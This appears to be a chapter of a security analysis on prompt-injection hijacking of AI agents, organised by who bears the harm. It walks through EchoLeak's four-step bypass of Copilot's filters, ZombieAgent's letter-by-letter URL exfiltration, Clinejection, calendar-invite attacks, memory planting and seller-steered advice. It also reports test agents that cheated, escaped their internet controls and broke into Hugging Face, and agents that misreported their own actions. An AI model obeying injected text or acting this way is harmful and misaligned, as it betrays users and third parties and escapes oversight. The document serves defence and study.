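The attacker set up a website that looked like the documentation for a Python library, a package of reusable code. The attacker filled the page with search terms so that an agent trying to fix a missing library was likely to find it. In text placed outside the visible area, the attacker claimed that an error would disappear once the agent bought a developer licence for $3. The attacker repeated the offer in the page's search-engine metadata, which some agents may treat as more reliable than ordinary text. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, and buyers who used cryptocurrency received a fake licence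 key.

This differs from the PayPal example because the payment looks like part of the job. An agent that has to get code working may well need a licence, and $3 is a believable price. The attacker also didn't need to know who the user was, only that programmers' agents look for libraries when something is missing.

Zscaler connected the site to ten repositories on GitHub, where programmers share code. Each linked to a similar website, and one of those websites was the page selling running shoes that Unit 42 had reported in March as a separate case. This overlap between the reports suggests that one operator ran several of the sites, a connection that scans of individual pages would miss.

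For the test, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit but no real money, and ran it with 26 different models. Four paid, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that described the copy as the authoritative address. No model accepted the copy when it also had the official site for comparison. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

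These results come from a test without real money, so they can only show that some models would be vulnerable, not the "measurable real-world impact" that Zscaler claims. The attacker's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. Even a payment of the right size would be weak evidence that an agent had paid, because the page also tries to sell the fake licence to human programmers.

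Later accounts can easily lose this distinction. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Zscaler's report documents no such loss by an agent's user.

A supplier whose tool is already part of an agent has a stronger position than someone who publishes a fake documentation page. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) lists the tools a model uses, alongside its data, as places where an attacker can insert instructions, and adds that this may work without any input from the user. The model's input includes a description of each tool, so the supplier's words can reach the model before it reads any email or web page. The supplier also controls what the tool returns.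 Nobody can review every page an agent might read, but a deployer can reduce the risk from tools by reviewing them before installation, as long as the review also covers later updates.

### Businesses seeking recommendations

Some adversaries are ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant favourable statements about themselves in the memory of AI assistants. Many assistants now keep facts and preferences between conversations, such as a user's wish for formal replies. An entry that names a company as a trusted source could therefore influence answers long after the user has forgotten where it came from.

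Companies using this method put the pre-filled links described earlier behind a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. The link contains a request to summarize the page, as the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some links also contained whole paragraphs of advertising.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found about 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products. Every case involved a real business rather than a known criminal. The companies needed little skill, because free tools generate the buttons. The tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

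Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many users clicked, how many memories changed or how many recommendations differed as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its Copilot assistant. The number of companies involved is probably larger than Microsoft found, because it searched only links in email and the buttons are on websites.

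A company that deliberately plants a memory in a user's assistant is an adversary, even if it breaks no law, believes in its product and sells a good one, because it tries to make the assistant less impartial than the user expects. The user can normally recognise an advertisement and discount it, but a planted memory looks like the user's own preference, and the company hides the instruction in a button that promises something else. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance director who clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, commits millions to a supplier on the assistant's advice.

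The definition does not cover every business that writes for AI readers. Google found website owners who instructed AI summarizers to add relevant context, and considered this harmless because it helped readers. The distinction depends mainly on whether the instruction serves the user's task and whether it still has an effect after that task ends. An instruction to mention a correction on the page serves the task and has no later effect, unlike an instruction to prefer the page's owner in all future conversations.

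A lawful business can also help a criminal. Microsoft points out that many of the websites have comment sections or forums. If an assistant has learned to treat the whole site as authoritative, it may give extra weight to whatever a stranger writes there.

### Other users of a shared agent

Planted memories are more dangerous when several people share an agent. In Microsoft's cases, each victim has to click a link, but if the agent keeps one memory for a whole team, a single entry can affect everybody. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and some idea of what colleagues will ask. They might want the agent to recommend a particular supplier or give a false answer about a customer.

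The documented case is MINJA, an attack Mia and colleagues describe that targets an agent's memory through ordinary queries. It is a research demonstration, so it doesn't show how often people attack their colleagues this way, but it does show that anyone allowed to talk to an agent may also be able to write to its memory. A deployer can prevent this by keeping a separate memory for each user, but then the agent can't use what it learns from one employee to help another.

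### Agents that relay hostile content

Many systems divide a task among several agents. An orchestrator agent decides what to do next and gives work to others that browse the web, read files or run code. Triedman and colleagues tested whether this division offers some protection, given that the agent that reads a hostile page need not be the one that can run programs.

The experiments used three open-source systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with little change to their default settings. The attack is the one in Jha's lecture, in which a false error message leads the orchestrator to have another agent run a malicious file. In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file on the computer, and that file contains the false error message.

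The malicious file opens a reverse shell, a connection through which the attacker can type commands on the victim's computer. In the main experiment, a web page first led the agents to download the file. The researchers tried two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of error message, and ran each combination ten times. They altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt and stopped.

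Averaged over the models, the web attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the system. It succeeded every time against one AutoGen configuration using GPT-4o-mini, but in only 2 per cent of runs against MetaGPT using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The experiments used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions, which newer models have replaced, so these rates don't apply to current systems.

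The systems using GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user directly asked for it, but they ran it in 58 to 90 per cent of cases when the request came through a web page and another agent's report. Triedman and colleagues explain this as a confused deputy problem, in which a program that holds authority from one party is tricked by another into misusing it. The agent that reads the page passes on the attacker's demand, and the orchestrator treats it as a trustworthy report.

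Caution by a single agent didn't always help. In several runs, the agent that writes code recognised the danger and added a warning to the code, but told the orchestrator only that it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. In one run, an agent finished describing a harmless file, explored the folder without being asked, and ran a malicious file it found there. In that case, the attacker would have needed the user only to have the malicious file in the same folder, not to open it.

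Triedman and colleagues call the user "an unwitting victim, not the instigator of the attack", which correctly distinguishes their attack from jailbreaking. On the definition used here, the attack is a more effective form of indirect prompt injection, because a false error message that tells a model to run a file is an instruction in untrusted content. It works because it looks like a routine problem to solve. Triedman and colleagues claim that their method differs from indirect injection, which succeeded in at most 1 per cent of their runs, but they tried only three existing injection templates.

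The adversary is still whoever wrote the page or file, not the agents that relay its contents. Those agents are not trying to harm anyone, and their user may control all of them. The relay reduces the access the adversary needs, because a page that only a browsing agent reads can affect an agent that runs code. A deployer therefore has to treat a report as untrusted if the agent that wrote it has read untrusted content.

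### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks when their agents bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to the agents' attempts to cheat on their test by finding solutions elsewhere. It describes such actions as ones "that no human directed".

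Agents in this case adopted goals from messages whose writers had no authority over them, as happens in a hijacking, but the writers were other agents in the same tests. Neither investigation reports an outsider who planted instructions to turn the agents against OpenAI or Hugging Face, so this was not a hijacking.

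## The user as the victim

Most accounts of hijacking name the user as the person who suffers. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, write that in an indirect prompt injection "the user is the victim". The reasoning behind this runs roughly as follows:

1. The user gives the agent an honest task.
2. The agent acts with the user's authority, so it can open, change or send whatever the user has let it reach.
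3. A hijacked agent uses that authority for the adversary's purposes.
4. Whatever the user's authority reaches belongs to the user.
5. Therefore, the harm falls on the user.

The first premise excludes users who attack their own agents, and the third only defines hijacking. The second and fourth describe how people set agents up, and either can be false. The second is false for a shop's service agent, for example, because the agent acts with the shop's authority, and whoever hijacks it spends the shop's money. It holds best for personal assistants and browser agents, which work inside accounts the user has already opened.

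### Hardy's confused deputy

The second and third premises describe a confused deputy, the problem that Triedman and colleagues found in multi-agent systems. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. It kept these in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

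Hardy asks who is to blame and rejects the obvious fixes. Tymshare could not limit the compiler to writing in the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking writes to the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files in its directory exposed. The code was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

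His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer with no capability for the billing records would have none to supply, and could not make the compiler write to them just by naming the file.

In this story, the person who runs the program causes the harm and the company that installed it is the victim, which is the reverse of a hijacking. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, stay close to Hardy's version. They define a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own permissions to give users something they have no right to, as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent looks them up. They treat indirect prompt injection as a separate kind of attack. *Delegation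 Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorisation in multi-agent systems, uses the term more broadly, for any agent with legitimate authority that pursues an attacker's goal because of injected content.

The broader sense covers hijacking and keeps the part of Hardy's story that matters for the victim, which is that one party supplies the authority and another decides how the program uses it. But an agent's confusion has a different source. When an email hijacks a mail assistant, all the authority comes from the user, and the email adds only text. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, similarly distinguishes traditional cases, where the doubt is over which party the deputy serves, from agent cases, where it is over what that party wanted.

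This makes Hardy's remedy less effective. The Tymshare customer chose the output file, so a single act could identify the file and authorise its use. Someone who asks an agent to deal with the week's email hasn't chosen any particular message or recipient, and the agent needs access to all of them to do the job. Capabilities still help with narrower tasks, because an agent asked to list meetings doesn't need a capability for controlling the heating. *AgentCap* (2026) is one proposal to authorise agents' actions this way.

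David C, who doubts that prompt injection has a complete remedy, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger can't open the user's files, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't open them either. The rule would stop most thefts, but it would also stop the agent from sending a new client a document from the user's files in reply to an email, which is the sort of thing people want a mail assistant to do.

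### Whether the agent is also a victim

In *PerplexedBrowser*, the security company Zenity Labs describes how it hijacked a browser agent by tricking the agent rather than the user. In an ordinary fraud, the person who believes the lie usually also loses the money, whereas a hijacked agent acts on the lie and someone else bears the loss.

An agent owns no money or private data, so it can't be a victim in the sense used here. Hardy's compiler lost nothing when it destroyed the billing records. An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory or keep it busy with pointless work, but the harm falls on the user who gets bad advice or on whoever pays for the computing time. A reader who thinks language models have a welfare of their own may disagree, although the user's losses would be the same either way.

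The agent is the attacker's instrument, though an unusual one, because a developer can train it to refuse. Comparing it to a deputy is useful because a deputy might notice that something is wrong.

### What the user can lose

Nassi and colleagues list what a private user of an assistant has at stake: personal data, the applications and devices that the assistant controls, and the user's "mode and mood", by which they mean things like present location, live image and state of mind. For working out who is harmed and how badly, it is more useful to sort the losses by what happens to the user:

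- **Data.** The attacker obtains emails, files or passwords. The user can change a password but can't retrieve a letter that a stranger has read.
- **Money.** The agent pays the attacker or buys something the user didn't want. A bank may reverse the payment if the user notices in time.
- **Control.** The attacker takes over an account or operates a device, such as a lock or a camera.
- **Information withheld.** The agent leaves out something the user needed to know, such as the email about the contract deadline.
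- **Distorted choice.** The user makes a decision on advice that the attacker has shaped.

Nassi and colleagues score each such threat for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage, and take the highest of the four scores. They combine this with a likelihood score and conclude that 73 per cent of the threats they analysed pose a high to critical risk. The likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, based on factors such as the equipment, skill and preparation it requires. It does not measure how many people want to carry one out, so the 73 per cent figure does not indicate how often users will suffer such attacks.

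The method also underrates the last two losses in the list. Nassi and colleagues class the deletion of a calendar event as minor because the user can easily reschedule the meeting, but this assumes that the user knows the event is missing. In another of their attacks, the assistant urges the user to invest in a project on Kickstarter, a fundraising website. They rate the financial damage as negligible, although the user could lose whatever they invest.

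### Hijacking by calendar invitation

Nassi and colleagues carried out their attacks on their own accounts, against Gemini on the web and on phones and against Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and could hide the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Some calendar settings add an invitation before the recipient has responded. The instructions took effect when the user asked the assistant about upcoming meetings.

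Gemini's assistants divide their work among several agents under an orchestrator, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. The agent that read the calendar therefore couldn't operate the user's home by itself. The attackers got around this by telling the assistant to wait until the user said something like "thanks". The calendar agent passed on this instruction with its results, and when the user thanked the assistant, the orchestrator started the agent for home devices. In separate trials, that agent opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights. Other invitations deleted an event from the calendar or, on Android phones, put the user on video in the attacker's Zoom meeting.

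Nassi and colleagues consider a range of adversaries, including burglars and obsessive fans, but also the victim's boss or spouse. Users can set their calendars to accept invitations only from people they know, which would stop many strangers but not a spouse.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the assistant's sensitive actions, handling links more strictly and adding classifiers to detect injections. Google says all users had these protections before the study came out. Nassi and colleagues estimate that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had carried out the attacks on Google's own products and filmed them.

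Zenity Labs used a calendar invitation to hijack the agent in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The agent can act in the user's accounts. When the user asked it to handle the appointment, it followed instructions in the invitation, opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. The attack took less than a minute. Comet produced internal safety warnings, but only after the agent had sent the data.

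A second attack targeted the user's passwords. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* reports that instructions in English and Hebrew steered the agent to 1Password, a password manager. The agent could search for passwords there or change the master password, which gave the attacker the entire account. The attack worked only if the user had installed the 1Password extension and left it unlocked, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*.

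Zenity calls its attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything. But in The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, the user first asks Comet to deal with the appointment. Nassi and colleagues faced the same difficulty and chose "1/2-click", because people check their calendars several times a day anyway. That term better describes most hijackings, in which the victim only makes a routine request.

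Zenity told Perplexity about the flaws in October 2025. Particle.news reports that Perplexity released a fix on 23 January 2026, which the researchers bypassed. Perplexity then blocked the agent from all local files, and by 13 February Zenity found that the attacks no longer worked. 1Password issued an advisory and added stricter settings. Zenity Labs (2026) made the flaws public on 3 March. Zenity sells protection for agents, so it has a reason to make the flaws sound alarming, but Perplexity is unlikely to have issued two fixes unless they were real. Neither Zenity nor Nassi and colleagues report that anyone used these attacks on a real victim.

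Users need protections like the block on local files, which works even if the model obeys the attacker. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, though some models were much harder to attack than others.

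An attacker can also use an agent's access without giving the model any hostile text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the company Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check whether a click was real. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click to make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, this happened silently. Because no injection is involved, the case is closer to Hardy's compiler than to the calendar attacks, and checking that clicks are real is an ordinary remedy.

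### Sellers who steer the agent's advice

A user who learns that an agent has sent away a tax return or opened a window will know they were harmed. It is less clear whether an attacker has harmed a user who agreed to the outcome and got a working product. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with a seller who wants a personal agent to recommend its product.

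The seller in their experiment can write only the text that accompanies its own product. It can't see the user's private information, change the product's published facts or give the agent new tools. The agent, however, can read the user's notes and preferences. The seller therefore writes general instructions that would work on any user, and leaves the agent to fill in the personal details. These tell the agent to do three things:

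- Keep the seller's product as the main recommendation.
- Find true connections between the product and what the agent knows about the user.
- Offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist.

The test used 24 kinds of decision, each with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, for a total of 144 test blocks per condition. In each block, the agent compared three products. Depending on the difficulty, the seller's product was better than its rivals, about as good, or worse, but it always met the user's core requirements. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models, including GPT-5, acted as the user. Wang and colleagues ran the tests in three existing environments for agents that offer help without being asked, and compared the seller's instructions with neutral text.

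| Environment | How the assistant comes to advise the user | Acceptance with neutral text | Acceptance with the seller's instructions | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | It works alongside the user and can read local notes | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | A separate step first decides whether to intervene | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | It retrieves what it remembers about the user | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 points |

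Acceptance here means the simulated user explicitly chose the seller's product. The figures are averages over the six user models, and acceptance rose for every user model in every environment.

The agent's use of private information to connect the product to the user accounted for much of the rise in acceptance. When GPT-5 played both assistant and user in PARE, telling the agent to promote the product raised acceptance from 11.8 to 43.8 per cent. Also telling it to use the user's private information raised acceptance to 79.9 per cent. When the seller instead asked the agent to promote the product and offer help, the agent recommended it 97.9 per cent of the time, but the user accepted in only 34 per cent of cases.

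This also makes the largest figures harder to interpret. With neutral text, GPT-5 almost never related the seller's product to the user's private information in PARE or TGL. In ProPerSim, it did so whenever it recommended the product, and there the rise was smallest. Some of the 77.4-point rise may therefore have occurred because personal advice is more convincing than general advice, whoever it favours. To separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of favouring the seller, Wang and colleagues would have needed an assistant told to personalise its advice about whichever product suited the user best. Their tests of five other assistants are another reason for caution. With GPT-5 as the user, acceptance rose by an average of 27.9 points in PARE, 32.9 in TGL and 26.7 in ProPerSim. A more cautious estimate of the seller's gain is around 30 points, which is still large.

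### Whether a satisfied customer has been harmed

One can argue that the user hasn't been harmed. The product met every core requirement, and the user made the final decision. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the seller even instructs the agent to give the real price and limitations and not to invent facts. In a follow-up test, the simulated users rejected every proposal with the wrong configuration, even when the agent described it at length. Sellers have always tried to make their products look good, and a customer who buys a decent product after a good sales pitch isn't usually called a victim.

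This argument is weakest when the product is worse than its rivals. In one task, the user wants a grocery membership with weekly deliveries for a family that needs gluten-aware handling. The seller's membership costs $105.60 a year, has no saved shopping lists and offers only crude control over substitutions. The two rivals cost $92.16 and $96.00 and are better on all these points. When GPT-5 was the assistant and the text was neutral, no simulated user accepted the seller's product in any task where it was inferior. With the seller's instructions, 12.5 to 89.6 per cent accepted it, depending on the environment and the user model.

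A user can also lose by buying a product when they would have been better off buying nothing. When GPT-5 played both parts in PARE, the user accepted one of the three products in about 36 per cent of cases with neutral text and about 90 per cent with the seller's instructions. Most of the seller's new customers would otherwise have accepted nothing, which may have been the right decision for some of them.

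If the seller's product is the best of the three, the user loses no money. The case for harm then depends on how the user came to choose it. Someone who asks an agent to compare products expects the comparison to serve their own interests, and lets the agent read private notes for that reason. The seller never sees the notes but has the agent use them in a sales pitch. A client would have a complaint against a human adviser who secretly took instructions from a seller, even if the advice was sound.

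The second answer is more convincing, provided that we distinguish being wronged from suffering a loss. The definition of a victim used here includes damage to a person's freedom of choice, and a person can't weigh advice properly without knowing whose interests it serves. Still, a user who ends up with the best product has much less to complain about than one whose passwords were stolen.

Definitions based only on the agent's actions can miss this harm. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that reads a recipe website while ordering ingredients, and the site tells it which payment card to use. They call this a security violation even though the payment serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. Their formal definition of a secure action, however, allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source as long as the action serves the task. The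 definition separately requires every action to serve the task, so the condition about sources never excludes anything. It would therefore classify the card payment as secure, and probably also the recommendation of a suitable product for a seller's reasons.

Wang and colleagues also looked at what happens when the user resists. In one of 25 longer tasks, a software company asks to publish a thank-you message the user sent privately to its support staff. The user refuses. The hijacked assistant suggests signing it with only a first name and asks the user to reconsider, then accepts a second refusal and sends nothing to the company without permission. When GPT-5 played both the user and the assistant, the number of tasks in which the user agreed to everything the outsider wanted rose from two to six under attack. When Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user with the same assistant,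 the user never agreed to everything under attack.

All these users were language models, so the experiment can't show how many people would accept the seller's product. Acceptance also varied widely between models. In TGL with neutral text, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted the product in 1.4 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 35.4 per cent. Real customers might be more suspicious than either model, or they might trust an assistant that has served them well for months. The experiment is better evidence about the assistant, which changed its advice even though the products stayed the same.

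### What belongs to other people

The argument's fourth premise, that everything the user has authority to access or control belongs to the user, is often false. Zenity points out that the files Comet could open on a work computer might include the employer's source code, its customers' data and the keys to its internal systems. Even a private inbox contains other people's messages, and a hijacked agent that opens a window endangers everyone who lives in the house. A user who asks an agent to accept a meeting might therefore lose nothing of their own, even if the attack exposes the employer's source code and its customers' private data.

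## Victims other than the user

Many threat models treat the user as the victim of a hijacking even when the user loses nothing. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write that users and agent systems can suffer from an attack, and mention nobody else. Writers do this because the same person often has several roles, which they then treat as one.

A burglary makes the roles easier to tell apart. A thief steals a plumber's van, drives it to a house and takes the jewellery. The jewellery is the target and the van is the instrument. The household is a victim, and so is the plumber, who loses a day's work. If the household is insured, the insurer pays for the jewellery. The thief's use of the van doesn't make the burglary an attack on the plumber.

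In a hijacking, the target is what the adversary wants, such as a customer list or a stranger's savings. The instrument is the agent, along with the accounts and tools it uses. The victims are everyone whose money, data, safety or freedom of choice the attack damages, whether or not the adversary had them in mind. The payer is whoever finally bears the financial loss, perhaps a bank that refunds its customer. Some losses have no payer because money can't undo them, as when a stranger reads someone's medical record.

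### A test for finding victims

A deployer can find most of the possible victims in two steps:

1. List everything the agent can read, change or spend, and write down whom each item belongs to or describes.
2. Go through the agent's possible actions and ask whom each one could affect who isn't already on the list.

A hijacked mail assistant at an accountancy firm could harm two groups. The first includes the firm itself, clients whose tax returns are in the mailbox, and colleagues whose salaries come up in old messages, because the assistant can read their information. The second is anyone with an email address, because the assistant can write to them. If the deployer removes the assistant's ability to send email, the second group becomes very small, but the first doesn't change.

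Kim and colleagues rate agents on seven aspects of their design, two of which correspond roughly to these steps: how sensitive the data within an agent's reach is, and whether the agent can only reply, can also look things up, or can change things. These ratings measure how much an agent can reach and do, but not whose data it can reach or whom its actions affect. A website's chatbot that holds no secrets but can send email would score low for sensitive data, yet it could harm many strangers.

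The test identifies possible victims, whether or not they are likely to be harmed. For an agent that can browse freely, the second list includes almost everybody. The list is still worth making because most people on it have no say in how the deployer sets up the agent.

### An employer's files

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that they could extract a company's files by sending one of its employees an email. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and any file the employee can open. They named it EchoLeak, and public registers of security flaws list it as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot can't send email by itself, so the researchers needed another way to get the data out. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe four steps:

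1. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected commands. The researchers worded their email as a request to its human reader, such as a request to compile confidential project files, and the classifier missed it.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it overlooked a less common notation that puts the address at the end of the text. The email got Copilot to use that notation for a link containing the stolen data.
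3. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead. The program that displays Copilot's answers loads images automatically.
4. Microsoft blocked images from unapproved addresses. However, its approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other addresses, so the researchers sent the request through that.

The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which a prompt injection caused data theft in a working product. That seems overstated, since only researchers carried out the attack, and Willison had already listed several products with similar flaws in 2023.

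One threat model for an attack on Copilot shows how easily the user can be confused with the victim. The adversary's goal is "sensitive information from the target organization's internal files", but the entry for the victim describes an employee who uses Copilot. The attacker gets in through the employee, who may lose only some standing with their boss. The employer loses its secrets, and the files may also describe clients and staff who have never used Copilot. The number of people harmed depends on how many files the employee can open, which an administrator usually decides.

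An employer in this position at least has a good reason to pay for protection, because it decides whether its staff may use the assistant and suffers most of the loss if something goes wrong.

### People in mailboxes and company records

Companies also store details about people who are neither staff nor established customers. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, lets companies add a form to their websites where prospective customers (leads) enter their details. Employees can ask Salesforce's AI agent product, Agentforce, about these leads. Researchers at Noma Security found that an attacker could enter instructions for the agent in the form, and reported the flaw, which they called ForcedLeak, in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 and affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the form enabled.

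The attack began when an employee asked the agent about the attacker's entry. The planted text, which Willison (2025) reproduces in *ForcedLeak*, contained instructions for the agent to count the company's leads, say what colour red and yellow make, list the leads' email addresses, and display an image whose web address included that list. The colour question contributed nothing to the theft, so it may have been a check that the agent was obeying.

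In a real attack of this kind, the company would lose a list of prospects, but the employee wouldn't be harmed. The people on that list may have asked only for a price, and would have no reason to know that an AI agent could read their details. The agent could read every lead's record, although the employee asked about only one. A deployer could prevent much of the harm by limiting the agent to that record, but the agent then couldn't answer questions about leads in general.

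An attack that steals a user's email can also harm the people who wrote it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ZombieAgent, which Zvika Babo of the security company Radware devised against ChatGPT when it had access to a user's email. After an earlier attack, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address, so that it couldn't attach stolen text. Babo's email got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit and telling ChatGPT to open them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. The attacker could then read the text from the sequence of visits. If it was a friend's letter about an illness, the friend would have more to lose than the user.

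EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ZombieAgent were demonstrations by researchers. In 2026, however, criminals harmed large numbers of people by using Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* describes how the attackers disguised their location to match the account owner's, started a password reset, and asked the assistant to change the email address on the account. The assistant then sent the confirmation code to the attackers.

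Meta disclosed in June that over 20,000 Instagram accounts had been hacked and stolen, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*. The attackers wanted some accounts for their short usernames, which can sell for six figures. Meta switched off the affected functions on 29 May, but people on Telegram had been discussing the weakness since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. Some owners told reporters that they couldn't reach a human through the usual support channels.

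The Decoder describes this attack as a prompt injection at its core, which seems wrong because the attackers were the assistant's users and openly asked for something it was able to do. Meta had failed to check that the person asking owned the account. A confirmation sent to the existing email address, which The Decoder recommends, would have stopped the attack however the model handled the request. The case is misuse by a user, not a hijacking, but it shows that people can lose an account through an agent they have never used.

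### People downstream of a coding agent

A coding agent can harm people who install the software it works on. Cline is an open-source coding tool that had passed five million installations by early 2026. People report faults in it by opening an "issue" on GitHub. In December 2025, the maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked.

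The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the danger later that month. Writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, he explains how a single issue could give an attacker control of Cline's releases:

1. The system copied the issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. A title that posed as a tool error told the agent to install a helper package, which ran the attacker's code before the model had any chance to inspect it.
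2. That code filled the project's cache, a temporary store that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub then deleted the older files to make room.
3. The attacker's code put altered files in their place.
4. At night, the job that builds Cline's test releases loaded the altered files, and the attacker obtained the keys for publishing Cline. The keys for test releases also worked for finished ones.

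Khan tried the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent obeyed every time. The maintainers had restricted the agent's permissions so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the software. A list of possible victims based on those permissions would have included hardly anyone except the readers of the agent's replies. But any code running on the agent's machine could also write to the cache, which wasn't among the permissions. Identifying possible victims therefore has to start from what an agent can actually reach.

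Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several more times to contact the maintainers. They acted only when he published the flaw on 9 February, removing the agent within 30 minutes. Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that the maintainers also deleted the wrong key for npm, a service programmers use to download packages, and left the exposed key working. On 17 February someone used the exposed key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent. The maintainers replaced the package about eight hours later.

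The attacker probably got the key by hijacking the agent, but this is unproven. Khan says only that the attacker "presumably" exploited the same flaw. He had seen signs of cache tampering around the start of February but could not tell how the intruder had got in. In a statement included in the AI Incident Database's record of the case, Khan denies having tested anything on Cline's own repository.

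The number of people affected is also uncertain. Rizwan gives no figure, and The Hacker News (2026) reports only that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counts about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so the number of affected computers was probably lower. It was certainly far below five million, since the attack didn't touch Cline's extensions for code editors.

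Rizwan and Likhith disagree about how much harm these people suffered. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and poses no security risk. Likhith says that installing it secretly is dangerous because it can run commands, read files and keep working in the background after the user removes Cline. Cline has an interest in playing down the incident, and StepSecurity sells protection against such attacks. Likhith's most alarming example, a flaw that gave attackers full control of OpenClaw, affected only versions before 2026.1.29, and the altered package fetched the latest version. Rizwan's description is still too mild, because someone who unknowingly has an agent with wide access to their computer has lost some control over that computer, even if nobody uses the agent against them.

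Nobody knows what the attacker was after. The attacker probably used the issue-handling agent and then the package, and the victims were the people who installed the package. Most of the known burden fell on the maintainers, who checked every release since December and brought in outside security firms. Each affected developer also had to clean up a machine.

### Messages that spread by themselves

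When a hijacked agent sends messages, the recipients can become victims too. In the 2024 experiment by Cohen and others with self-copying emails, a recipient whose own assistant obeyed the message could lose confidential data and become the email's next sender. A recipient without an assistant would only get a strange email, perhaps from someone they trusted.

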